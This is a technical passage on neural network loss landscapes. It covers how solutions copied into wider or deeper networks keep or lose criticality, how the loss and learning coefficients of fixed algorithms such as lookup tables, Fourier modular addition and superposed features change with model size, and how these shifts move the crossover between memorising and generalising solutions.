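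$$\mathbb{E}[e\,\sigma(wx+b)]=0,\quad a\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\sigma'(wx+b)\,x]=0,\quad a\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\sigma'(wx+b)]=0,\quad \mathbb{E}[e]=0.$$

A network with two hidden units can have the same incoming weight $w$ and bias $b$ in both units, with outgoing weights $(1-\alpha)a$ and $\alpha a$. The two contributions add up to $a\,\sigma(wx+b)$, so the output and $e$ are the same as in the one-unit network for every $x$. The derivative with respect to either outgoing weight is $\mathbb{E}[e\,\sigma(wx+b)]$, which is zero. The derivatives with respect to the first unit's incoming weight and bias are $(1-\alpha)$ times those in the one-unit network, and the second unit's are $\alpha$ times those, so they are zero too. The new point is therefore critical for every value of $\alpha$. If $a$ isn't zero, different values of $\alpha$ are different parameter settings, so the single critical point becomes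 a line of critical points with the same loss.

*Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds a second construction, the silent unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and whose bias $\beta$ can take any value. The derivative with respect to its outgoing weight is $\sigma(\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[e]$, which is zero because of the output bias $c$. Its other derivatives are zero because each has the outgoing weight as a factor.

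Adding a unit with a zero outgoing weight and random, rather than zero, incoming weights also leaves the function unchanged. But the derivative of the loss with respect to the outgoing weight is then almost always nonzero, because it measures how well the unit's output correlates with the remaining error. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting*, prove for networks with one hidden layer and a nonzero loss that almost no choice of incoming weights gives a critical point, and that the exceptions are all saddles.

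Splitting $K$ times gives a $K$-dimensional flat set, provided no layer's weights are all zero. The sets are larger in deeper networks. The 2022 paper estimates their dimension as $K$ plus, for each pair of neighbouring layers, the product of the numbers of units added to the two layers. Adding 10 units to each of two hidden layers ($K=20$) therefore gives about $20+100=120$ flat directions. The parameter count also grows, so the number of flat directions alone does not determine the learning coefficient.

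### When a copied minimum stops being a minimum

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with two hidden units to a minimum on a small curve-fitting task, then split one unit to get three and then four. Each split added a flat direction, as the theorem predicts, and a direction in which the loss curves downward, so the minimum became a saddle. The 2022 paper proves that the numbers of upward, flat and downward directions may increase but never decrease when a solution is copied into a larger network this way.

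The copy reading has a problem if the copy is a saddle. Points arbitrarily close to it then have lower loss, so it can't be the best point $w^*$ of any solution, and the free energy formula gives it no learning coefficient. The points around it belong to whatever solution lies downhill. A copy of a solution that matches the truth exactly can't be a saddle, because no network can have lower loss. The simpler solution A has higher loss than B, so its copy could be a saddle.

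Saddles of this kind still affect training. In the 2021 experiments, a network with 500 tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) learned from 50 data points, and its loss first stalled when its output closely matched that of the best one-unit network. A 400-unit ReLU network stalled similarly on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Its units had formed 58 groups with nearly parallel incoming weights. After the researchers merged each group into one unit, the smaller network agreed with the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. Both runs started from small weights. Training does not always end at a copy of a smaller network's solution. For some quadratic networks, which square each unit's input, the wider trained versions do not contain the small solution.

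### The best available loss cannot rise

For the loss alone, criticality doesn't matter. If a wider network can reproduce every function of a narrower one, its lowest loss is at most as high:

$$L^*_{\text{wide}} \le L^*_{\text{narrow}}.$$

The same holds for any region of the wider network that includes the copy. The inequality applies to each solution separately, so it does not constrain the difference between their losses. If widening the network lowers A's loss from 0.30 to 0.20 and B's from 0.10 to 0.08, both solutions satisfy the inequality, and the loss gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

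A solution can be copied into a wider network if that network has the same layers, each at least as wide as before. This works for any activation function. With cross-entropy loss, the weights can keep growing, so there may be no finite critical point to copy, but the wider network can still compute the same function.

With a weight penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, the loss depends on how a solution is copied into the larger model. Splitting a unit with $a=w=1$ into two copies that each keep the full incoming weight but have half the outgoing weight raises the sum of squares from 2 to 2.5. For ReLU-type units without biases, *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem* (Zhang, Zhang and Luo, 2025) avoids this increase by multiplying both the incoming and the outgoing weights of copy $i$ by $c_i$, with $\sum c_i^2=1$,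 which preserves the function and the sum of squares. For other activations, adding a unit whose weights and bias are all zero changes neither the function nor the penalty, so the lowest penalised loss can't rise with width either.

Extra depth is harder to handle. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis*, insert a layer that acts linearly on the training inputs and undo its effect in the next layer. With ReLU, a unit can pass on a number $z$ by adding a large bias $B$ and letting the next layer subtract it, since $\text{ReLU}(z+B)-B=z$ whenever $z\ge -B$. An exact copy requires an activation with a straight segment, so with smooth functions such as tanh the copy is only approximate. Even with ReLU, the copy is exact only on the training inputs and their neighbourhoods, so the inequality holds for the training loss but can fail for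 the expected loss. When the task has finitely many inputs, as modular addition does, a large enough $B$ covers all of them. A layer with twice as many units can also copy $z$ exactly everywhere, as $\text{ReLU}(z)-\text{ReLU}(-z)$, although the result need not be a critical point.

More training examples also shrink Bai and colleagues' set of copies, because the inserted layer has to be linear on more inputs. Trained deep networks end up near such copies. In a ten-hidden-layer network trained on handwritten digits, five layers were almost linear, and merging them lowered the test accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.27%.

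Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, so an added layer that outputs zero changes nothing. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) describes six expansions that preserve the network's function exactly, including extra units, extra attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) and extra layers. Some of these require adjusting other weights. The normalisation step divides a vector by its root mean square, which falls when the vector is padded with zeros from $h$ to $\hat h$ coordinates, so the scaling parameters must be multiplied by $\sqrt{h/\hat h}$. A larger key dimension, which sets the size of the vectors that a head compares, requires larger key weights, so under a weight penalty this particular copy has a larger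 penalty than the original. *LEMON* (2023) also expands transformers without changing their function, but divides the outgoing weights unequally to break the symmetry between duplicated units.

### A lookup table

Addition modulo 31, where sums wrap around after 30, has 961 pairs of inputs and 31 possible answers. A network that stores the answers to $M$ pairs and gives every answer equal probability on the rest has an expected loss of $(1-M/961)\log 31$, which is 2.58 for 240 stored pairs and 1.72 for 480.

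Under the copy reading, the larger network still stores 240 pairs and the loss stays at 2.58. Under the method reading, it stores more pairs, and the loss falls linearly with the number stored, reaching zero at 961. The behaviour reading covers any network that has learned its training pairs and fails on the others, including networks that give confident wrong answers. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001, its loss on that pair is 6.9, twice the 3.43 of a uniform guess. The measured loss can therefore rise with size without violating the inequality, which applies to the best available parameters, not the ones training finds.

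### Modular addition by Fourier features

The rule-based solution treats numbers as angles. As *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) summarises earlier work, the network represents each input by waves of a few frequencies $k$, combines them into waves in $a+b$, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by

$$A\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{31}\right),$$

where $A$ is the strength of the waves. The score is highest at the correct answer.

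A copy of the smaller network's solution keeps the same frequencies and the same loss. If "the same algorithm" means the same method, a larger network can use more frequencies, and how much they help depends on the limits on the weights. With one frequency, the closest wrong answer scores only $0.02A$ below the correct one, so a lead of 10 needs $A\approx 490$. With all 15 frequencies, every wrong answer scores $-A/2$ and the correct one $15A$, so $A\approx 0.65$ is enough. Without a limit on $A$, a single frequency can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and extra frequencies hardly matter. Under a weight penalty, extra frequencies lower the loss with diminishing returns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus already gives a lead of the same order.

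More units can also make each frequency more precise. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) constructs a ReLU network in which each unit contributes a wave with random phases. The probability that this network answers correctly tends to 1 as its width grows.

The step from a copy of the method to a richer version can pass through a saddle of the kind described above. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a two-layer quadratic network that learns modular addition by acquiring Fourier components one at a time, strongest first, with each new component emerging at a saddle. Networks that are too small may not learn the same method. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single trained unit need not settle on one frequency. It also notes that an existing theorem deriving Fourier features from margin maximisation assumes at least $4(p-1)$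 units for modulus $p$, or 120 for modulus 31. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each unit of a 512-unit network trained on modulus 23 used one frequency, and together the units covered all 11.

### Polygons with a third dimension

We can calculate from the same published losses as before what happens to the polygons in the toy model of superposition if the network can use three numbers instead of two.

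A two-dimensional solution can be copied into three dimensions by setting the third coordinate of every weight vector to zero. The network depends on the third coordinates $z_i$ only through the products $z_iz_j$, so all first derivatives with respect to them vanish at zero. The flat polygon is therefore still a critical point, but it is no longer a minimum. Chen and colleagues show that the pentagon is a minimum in the plane, up to rotation and the free parameters of the dropped input. In three dimensions, moving neighbouring corners to opposite sides of the plane lengthens the vectors and reduces the overlap between neighbours, both of which lower the loss. One neighbouring pair has to stay on the same side because five is odd. The hexagon is a saddle for the same reason as the pentagon.

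Tilting the hexagon's corners alternately up and down leads to the octahedron, whose six unit vectors point both ways along three axes. With zero biases its loss is exactly zero, because any two different vectors have a dot product of 0 or −1 and ReLU removes the negative values. The best arrangement that always outputs zero for the sixth input has a loss of $1/18$.

| | In the plane | Copied into three dimensions | Best arrangement in three dimensions |
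|---|---|---|---|
| Five inputs reconstructed | 0.0687 | 0.0687 | 0.0556 |
| Six inputs reconstructed | 0.0482 | 0.0482 | 0 |
| Loss gap | 0.0206 | 0.0206 | 0.0556 |

If the complexity gap stayed at 1.5, the crossover would move from 445 examples to about 130 under the method reading and stay at 445 under the copy reading. The gap would probably change, though, since the sixth input now has four parameters instead of three. The behaviour reading needs a new test, because counting polygon corners doesn't carry over to solid shapes. Counting the inputs that the network reconstructs still works, but it puts the flat pentagon and its tilted versions in the same class even though their losses differ.

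### One name for several mechanisms

The main objection to defining an algorithm by its behaviour is that this groups together networks that compute the same answers in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the settings or starting weights lead networks to learn different algorithms for modular addition from the same training data. Some networks add angles on a circle, others use a less intuitive procedure, and some run several procedures in parallel. If small networks mostly used one algorithm and large networks another, a plot of the loss gap against size would join two unrelated curves, and extrapolating from it would be a mistake. The number of mechanisms depends partly on the level of description, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* argues that the two procedures are versions of one abstract algorithm.

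A forecast of whether a larger model will memorise or generalise concerns its behaviour, so it need not identify the circuit responsible. The posterior partly supports grouping solutions by behaviour, because the probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the regions that produce it, and its free energy is therefore roughly the lowest among those regions. But the behaviour has a single loss and a single learning coefficient only as long as the same region has the lowest free energy. If a different region does so as the network grows, a crossover computed from the old values will be wrong, even though every network still passes the same tests.

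The reply therefore works for model sizes that someone has measured, but extrapolating to other sizes also requires evidence about the mechanism. One way to get that evidence is to remove parts of the network's representation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* does this for two networks on addition modulo 31, keeping or deleting a few frequencies at a time and measuring test accuracy. Both networks depend on a small set of frequencies, but one spreads that dependence over more of them, which you could not see from their answers alone.

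## How the lowest loss of a fixed algorithm changes with model size

The loss gap between two solutions can shrink in a larger network even when both improve, so forecasting the gap requires the loss of each algorithm at each size. Under the method reading, that is the lowest loss that any parameter setting using the method can reach. How fast it falls as the network grows depends on what the method lacks in the small network, and some methods lack nothing. A lookup table needs storage, a code that packs many quantities into one layer needs width, and a computation in several steps needs depth.

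### A rule that already fits

If a small network computes a rule exactly, its loss is already as low as the data allow, so adding units or layers can't lower it. This minimum is zero when the input determines the answer and higher when some answers are random. For example, if a fair coin decides one answer in ten, no network can get its average loss below 0.069 nats.

In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) trained transformers to recognise strings made of alternating blocks of a's and b's. With three blocks, every network from one layer to ten reached 100% accuracy. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that transformers with more layers than a computation needs tend to stretch the same steps over all of them. That evidence comes from similarities between layers, so it supports the idea that the algorithm stays the same but doesn't measure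 its loss.

### Storage

The loss of a memorising solution depends on how many bits each parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with data that contain no rule. They trained transformers on strings of 64 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and predicts), with each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every string contains 704 bits of information. A network that assigns a string the probability $p$ can compress it to $-\log_2 p$ bits. The network can compress these random strings only by memorising information about them, so the total bits saved across the dataset measure how much it has memorised. Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset until this total stopped growing, and took the maximum as the network's capacity.

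In 16-bit precision, networks of one to eight layers had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter, with individual networks ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. A fit across sizes gave about 3.6. In 32-bit precision the average was 3.83, so doubling the bits in each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. These capacities are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss better parameter settings.

Suppose 10,000 items each have a random label from 100 classes. Each label contains $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits, so all the labels together contain 66,439 bits. A network that only guesses has a loss of $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 5,000 parameters can store 18,000 bits, which lowers the loss by 1.8 bits (1.25 nats) per item. Storing all the labels takes about 18,500 parameters.

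| Parameters | Bits stored per item | Loss (nats) | Advantage over guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.9 | 3.98 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 1.8 | 3.36 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 18,500 | 6.64 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 40,000 | 6.64 | 0 | 4.61 |

The advantage over guessing grows linearly with the parameter count and then levels off. The table extrapolates, since the smallest network that Morris and colleagues measured had about 80,000 parameters. It also assumes that all items are equally common.

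The curve bends when the frequencies are unequal. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random binary sequences, with the sequence of rank $k$ appearing at a frequency proportional to $1/k$. The networks memorised them roughly in order of frequency. If the 10,000 labels followed the same pattern, 5,000 parameters would hold the 2,709 most common ones, which account for 87% of all examples. The advantage over guessing would then be 3.99 nats, compared with 1.25 for equal frequencies, and adding more parameters would increase it only a little.

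The size at which the table fits is quite uncertain, because some studies report capacities well below 3.6 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues found that capacity was proportional to parameter count, at 0.5 bits per parameter in one-layer networks and 1 bit in twelve-layer ones. They counted a sequence as memorised only once the network predicted 90% of its bits, so their figures exclude partial storage below that threshold. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for its small transformers. At 0.5 bits per parameter, the example table would need about 133,000 parameters, seven times as many as at 3.6.

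Part of the disagreement comes from training. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest network that memorises a set of random facts perfectly, tuning the training settings each time and allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data. The minimum width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, which would make capacity exponential in width. But the vocabulary also grew with the number of facts, and at the largest size the table of vocabulary vectors held 99% of all parameters. When every parameter is counted, capacity is 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for datasets of 1,560 facts or more. Total parameter count is therefore the safer measure of size for a memorising solution.

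Even so, capacity may depend on how the parameters are divided between depth and width. At a fixed width of 8, Basareh and colleagues found that capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers. A power law with exponent 0.65 fits their data, so doubling the depth multiplies capacity by about 1.6. The deeper networks also took more of the training budget to converge, so longer training might narrow the difference. Morris and colleagues found that going from one layer to eight lowered capacity from 3.74 to 3.19 bits per parameter at width 64, but raised it from 2.88 to 3.65 at width 256.

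### Width

Width limits a method that has to pass many separate quantities through one layer. The simplest case is a linear network with a hidden layer of $H$ units, which multiplies its input by a matrix that can act along at most $H$ independent directions. Each direction of the target matrix has a strength, called a singular value, and the best network keeps the $H$ strongest directions and omits the rest. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the excess squared error is the sum of the squares of the omitted singular values.

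For singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, the excess loss is 14 at width 1, 5 at width 2, 1 at width 3 and 0 at width 4 and above. If solution A uses only the strongest direction and solution B uses the strongest three, their loss gap is 0 at width 1, 9 at width 2 and 13 at every larger width. The gap rises in steps whose sizes depend on the task.

A network with ReLU units can do better than giving each feature its own direction by letting the weight vectors overlap, as the polygons do, although the overlap causes interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a larger version of the toy model, with up to 10,240 features and a width of $m$. They controlled the network's strategy with a training setting that changes the lengths of the weight vectors. When the setting strongly shrank the vectors, the network represented only the more frequent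 features. When it pushed their lengths towards 1, the network represented all features with overlap.

The two strategies respond differently to width. The loss from ignoring features is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored ones. If the $i$-th most common feature appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above 1, this loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$ in the ideal case where the network represents exactly $m$ features. The loss from overlap depends on geometry. For $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

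$$\kappa^2=\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)},$$

which is close to $1/m$ when there are many more vectors than dimensions. With 1,000 vectors it is 0.099 at width 10 and 0.009 at width 100. Liu and colleagues measured losses that fell roughly as $1/m$ under full overlap for many frequency distributions. For steep ones the exponent rose towards $2(\alpha-1)$. They present the rule that joins the two exponents as an observation, since they did not solve the model exactly.

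*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows that which of the two strategies has the lower loss can depend on the width $m$. In one of the paper's networks, 10,000 equally common features are each active with probability 0.005. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of about 0.0066 at any width. Representing all the features gives an error of about $0.88/m$ for each, according to the paper's approximate formula. The two errors are equal at a width of about 133, so ignoring every feature gives a lower loss below that width, and representing them all gives a lower loss above it.

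The network doesn't have to choose between all and nothing. Each feature it leaves out reduces the interference for the others. If it represents a share $q$ of the features, the same formula gives an average cost of

$$0.88\,\frac{q^2}{m} + 0.0066\,(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q\approx m/266$. The best share therefore rises steadily with width and reaches 100% at about 266 units. The trained networks show the same gradual increase. The exact widths are rough, because the formula assumes that the width is much larger than the number of active features.

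Storing features in overlap is easier to demonstrate than computing with them in overlap. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a toy network that has to compute more ReLU functions than it has units. The naive method gives one unit to each of as many functions as possible and ignores the others, so its loss falls linearly with width. The trained network at first seemed to do better, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traces that advantage to a matrix that mixed other inputs into the training targets. On clean data the trained network did not beat the naive loss of 0.0833, and a network trained on the mixed targets returned to that loss after further training on clean ones. But when Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs, it learned a dense solution in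 which every unit contributes to every output. This solution uses fewer units but has a higher error rate. So whether functions can share units, with a loss that declines smoothly as width grows, depends on the task.

### Depth

Some methods need a minimum number of steps. The standard example is induction, which a transformer performs with an induction head, a part that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do this for inputs of length $T$ only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision grows at least in proportion to $T$. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant number of heads and a constant embedding dimension, with precision growing like $\log T$.

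Their proof uses a sequence of $k$ random bits, with a marker in front of the one the network must return at the end. In a one-layer transformer, the weight that the final position gives to each bit can't depend on the token in front of it. The bits therefore reach the output through the same sums, one per head, wherever the marker is. Together, those sums must hold enough information to recover any of the $k$ bits, which takes at least about $k$ bits of information. In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can record which token comes before each bit, and the second can look up the marked one.

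The threshold depends on both depth and width. A wide enough one-layer transformer can solve the task up to some length, but a one-layer transformer of practical size fails on long inputs. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the comparison to induction heads that match the last several tokens instead of one, and proves that two layers are enough however many tokens the head matches.

Yang and colleagues derive a series of such thresholds. For transformers that round their numbers to fixed precision outside attention, they prove that $k$ layers can recognise strings with $k+2$ alternating blocks but not $k+3$. Training results closely matched this prediction for up to eleven blocks.

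| Blocks | Layers needed in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with that many layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The last row also shows that training can fail to find a solution that the network can represent. Ten layers are enough for twelve blocks in theory, but the trained network reached only 62%.

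*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) compares the losses of one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on the same random grammars, which build strings by applying rules in nested stages. In one set of grammars, the two losses fell together at first, but the one-layer network then stalled above the lowest achievable loss while the two-layer network reached it. With sparser grammars, the two losses were indistinguishable throughout. Extra depth helps only if the best method for the data needs the extra step. A large improvement can also take more than one added layer to complete. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025), which reports accuracy rather than loss, finds 0.55 with one layer and 0.98 with three on sequences from three-state random processes.

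### Pairs of algorithms

The loss gap between two algorithms combines two of these curves, one for each algorithm. The table shows the crossovers that the size rule gives for the main curve shapes, assuming the complexity gap stays fixed. A change in the complexity gap could outweigh the effect of any of these shapes.

| Simpler solution A | More complex solution B | Loss gap as the network grows | Crossover |
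|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Rule that already fits | Constant | Doesn't move |
| Constant guess | Lookup table | Grows, then stops | Moves earlier, then stays |
| Lookup table | Rule that already fits | Shrinks to zero | Moves later, then disappears |
| Ignoring rare features | Packing all features | Negative, rises to a peak, then shrinks | Appears, moves earlier, then later |
| One-layer method | Method that needs two layers | Jumps at two layers, then constant | Appears at a finite sample size, then stays |

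Suppose that a rule now produces the 10,000 labels in the third row. The gap between the table and the rule is 3.36 nats at 5,000 parameters, 0.86 at 15,000 and zero from about 18,500. From that size on, the posterior favours the table at every sample size, provided that the table is the simpler solution. If the rule is simpler, its loss is also never higher, so there is no crossover at any size. The gap closes only if the network never receives inputs outside the 10,000 items, because extra storage doesn't help on other inputs.

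The fourth row has the most complicated shape. Take feature frequencies that fall as $i^{-1.5}$. Liu and colleagues' exponents then give a loss of $a/\sqrt m$ for ignoring rare features and $b/m$ for packing all of them, with some constants $a$ and $b$. Their difference is zero at a width of $(b/a)^2$ and largest at four times that width. With the made-up values $a=0.4$ and $b=2$ and a complexity gap of 20, the crossover equation gives:

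| Width | Loss gap | Crossover sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | none |
| 30 | 0.0064 | about 32,700 |
| 50 | 0.0166 | about 11,300 |
| 100 | 0.0200 | about 9,100 |
| 400 | 0.0150 | about 12,600 |
| 2,500 | 0.0072 | about 28,500 |

The sample size at which one solution overtakes the other is smaller at width 100 than at either width 30 or width 2,500, so the apparent trend depends on which widths are compared. Near width 25, the loss gap passes through zero, so the crossover first appears at arbitrarily large sample sizes. By contrast, a method that needs two layers has its full advantage as soon as the model has a second layer, so its crossover begins at an ordinary sample size.

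The loss gap between two tables can also peak. Suppose the 10,000 labels come in mirrored pairs, so that one label in each pair determines the other. A table that exploits this needs only half the storage and is complete at about 9,200 parameters. At that size, its loss is 2.3 nats lower than that of a plain table, which is half full. The gap then shrinks to zero at about 18,500 parameters, when the plain table is complete too. Basareh and colleagues tested facts with this kind of symmetry and found that transformers needed less width for them than for unrelated facts. The saving vanished when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size. A gap that exists among the best parameters can therefore be absent from trained networks.

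### Curves fitted to total loss

The loss of language models changes smoothly with size, but this may not show how the loss of a fixed algorithm changes. Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, with a constant plus a term proportional to $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The exponent is close to the $-1$ that they expect from overlapping features. They also measured overlaps in the final layer, which turns the internal vector into scores for each token, and found that the overlaps fell roughly as $1/m$.

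*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, accepts that the measurements support this reading of the final layer but objects that they don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth grows with width in these models and also contributes to the loss, and that they couldn't separate out its contribution.

Even if overlap does explain the curve, total loss reflects only the solution that training reached, so it doesn't measure the loss gap between that solution and a rival. Total loss also averages over all tokens, so a rule that improves the prediction by a full nat on one token in a thousand changes the total by only 0.001 nats, which is easy to miss in a fitted curve. The algorithm may also change along the curve. In modular addition, Zhong and colleagues found sharp switches between the two known procedures as they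 varied the network's width and the strength of its attention.

The measurements on random strings avoid these problems because memorising the strings is the only way to lower the loss. When Morris and colleagues moved to web text, they had to use a second model to estimate how much a network could predict from general knowledge of language, and then subtract that amount. As the training set grew, measured memorisation fell when the second model was the same size as the first, but rose and then fell when the second model was larger.

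## How the degeneracy of a fixed algorithm changes with width and depth

Applying the size rule also requires each algorithm's learning coefficient at every model size. Extra units and layers can leave the coefficient unchanged, raise it or, in some deep networks, lower it. The effect depends mostly on whether the network can switch off the new parameters and whether the solution uses them.

### Spare units and layers in ReLU networks

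Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, proved an upper bound that fits the copy reading. A small ReLU network generates the data, with random noise added to its output, and a larger ReLU network learns from them. Layer 1 is the input. Layer $k$ has $H_k^*$ units in the small network and $H_k$ in the larger one. The larger network has at least as many layers, each at least as wide, and any additional layers are at least as wide as the small network's last hidden layer. Then the average free energy is at most $nS+\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}\log n+C$, where $S$ is the lowest achievable loss, $C$ doesn't depend on $n$, and

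$$\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}=\frac{P^*+(H_2-H_2^*)\,H_3^*}{2}.$$

Here $P^*$ is the number of parameters in the small network, where each unit has a bias and one weight for every unit in the layer below. The bound doesn't depend on the number of layers in the larger network. Spare width raises it only in the first hidden layer, where each spare unit adds $H_3^*/2$. This term disappears if the inputs are bounded or never negative.

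For example, a network with 2 inputs, two hidden layers of 3 units and 1 output has 25 parameters, which gives a bound of 12.5. A network with five hidden layers of 100 units has 40,801 parameters, and half of that is about 20,400. If the larger network learns from data that the smaller one generated, its bound is 12.5 for bounded inputs and 158 for unbounded ones.

The proof counts how many parameters need to be precise. If the network's output is within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the target, the excess loss is about $1/n$ per example, so the total over $n$ examples stays bounded. A parameter that has to stay within $1/\sqrt n$ of its best value multiplies the volume of good settings by about $n^{-1/2}$, so it adds $1/2$ to the bound. A parameter that can move within a fixed range adds nothing.

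ReLU units never output negative numbers, so from the second hidden layer on, a unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias always outputs zero, and its outgoing weights can have any value. This method can't keep a spare unit in the first hidden layer off for every input, because the raw inputs may have any size and sign. The spare unit's weights to the $H_3^*$ copied units in the next layer then have to be within $1/\sqrt n$ of zero, which produces the extra term. If the inputs are bounded, a sufficiently negative bias switches the unit off, and if they are non-negative, negative weights and a negative bias do.

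A spare layer multiplies its input by a matrix close to the identity, with small positive deviations, and adds positive biases. Its inputs come from ReLU units, so they are never negative, and the units that carry the signal are always on. The layer is then linear on every possible input, whereas the copies of Bai and colleagues were exact only near the training inputs. The output layer undoes the linear change the spare layers make, so their weights can vary within a range that doesn't shrink with $n$.

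This limits how late the crossover can come if solution B is such a copy and matches the truth. Learning coefficients are positive, so the complexity gap can't exceed B's coefficient. If that coefficient is at most 12.5 and the loss gap is 0.01, $R$ is at most 1,250 and the crossover comes no later than about 11,700 examples, whatever the width and depth.

The bound is less informative about the complexity gap itself. Upper bounds of 7 for A and 12.5 for B would allow a gap anywhere between −7 and 12.5. The theorem also doesn't apply to A, because A has a higher loss than the truth.

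The constant $C$ can also be large, since it depends on the size of the network. In the example with bounded inputs, each of the 97 spare units in each of the last four hidden layers stays off if its bias and its three weights from active units are negative. This condition fixes 1,552 signs. Under a prior that is symmetric about zero, the negative log probability of those signs is about 1,080 nats, while $12.5\log n$ is 115 at 10,000 examples. Most of this penalty applies to both solutions, so much of it should cancel in the comparison, but the theorem doesn't determine how much.

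### Width in linear networks

A spare linear unit affects the output unless its incoming or outgoing weights are close to zero, because no range of negative weights can switch it off. Copying a solution into a wider linear network therefore raises the solution's coefficient.

Take a network that multiplies $d$ inputs by one matrix to get $H$ hidden values, and by a second matrix to get $d$ outputs. The target is a $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$, meaning that it acts along $r$ independent directions. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression. Aoyagi and Watanabe found its exact coefficient for all sizes in 2005, and *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recalculates some cases and gets the same values. The general formula for linear networks, which Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, restate from a 2024 paper by Aoyagi, reduces here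 to

$$\lambda=\frac{(H+r)(4d-H-r)}{8},$$

plus $1/8$ if $H+r$ is odd. The formula holds for $H$ from $r$ up to $2d-r$. From there on, $\lambda$ stays at $d^2/2$, half the number of entries in the target matrix.

The coefficient is the sum of a part for the target and a part for the spare units. A $d\times d$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(2d-r)$ independent parameters, so the first part is $r(2d-r)/2$. The $h=H-r$ spare units must have zero net effect on the remaining $m=d-r$ directions, which adds $h(4m-h)/8$, again with $1/8$ more if $h$ is odd. For a single spare unit this is $m/2$. The unit contributes the product of its outgoing and incoming weights, so one of the two sets of $m$ weights has to vanish. Each set has coefficient $m/2$, and the rule for products of separate parameters takes the smaller of the two, which is also $m/2$. Later spare units add less than the first.

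The table compares a rank-one solution A with a rank-three solution B for $d=10$. Both are copied, so the loss gap stays at 0.01.

| Hidden units | Parameters | λ, rank 1 | λ, rank 3 | Complexity gap | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 18 | 25.5 | 7.5 | about 6,600 |
| 9 | 180 | 37.5 | 42 | 4.5 | about 3,700 |
| 15 | 300 | 48 | 49.5 | 1.5 | about 1,040 |
| 17 | 340 | 49.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 282 |
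| 19 | 380 | 50 | 50 | 0 | none: B at every n |

Both coefficients rise with width, but the rank-one solution's rises faster because that solution has two more spare units and more directions for them to disturb. Each extra hidden unit narrows the gap between the coefficients by 1/2 until it reaches zero at 18 units. As the gap narrows, the crossover moves to smaller sample sizes and then disappears.

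The table is idealised, because the rank-one solution isn't a minimum when the target has rank three. A spare unit can lower the loss by picking up one of the missing directions, so the solution is a saddle, like the flat pentagon in three dimensions. The rank-one coefficients are exact only for a rank-one target. Moving downhill from the saddle can reduce the total loss over $n$ examples by at most $n$ times the loss gap. This bound is 1 nat at 100 examples, when the two targets are hardly distinguishable, but 66 nats at 6,600. The saddle therefore matters a great deal at most of the crossovers in the table.

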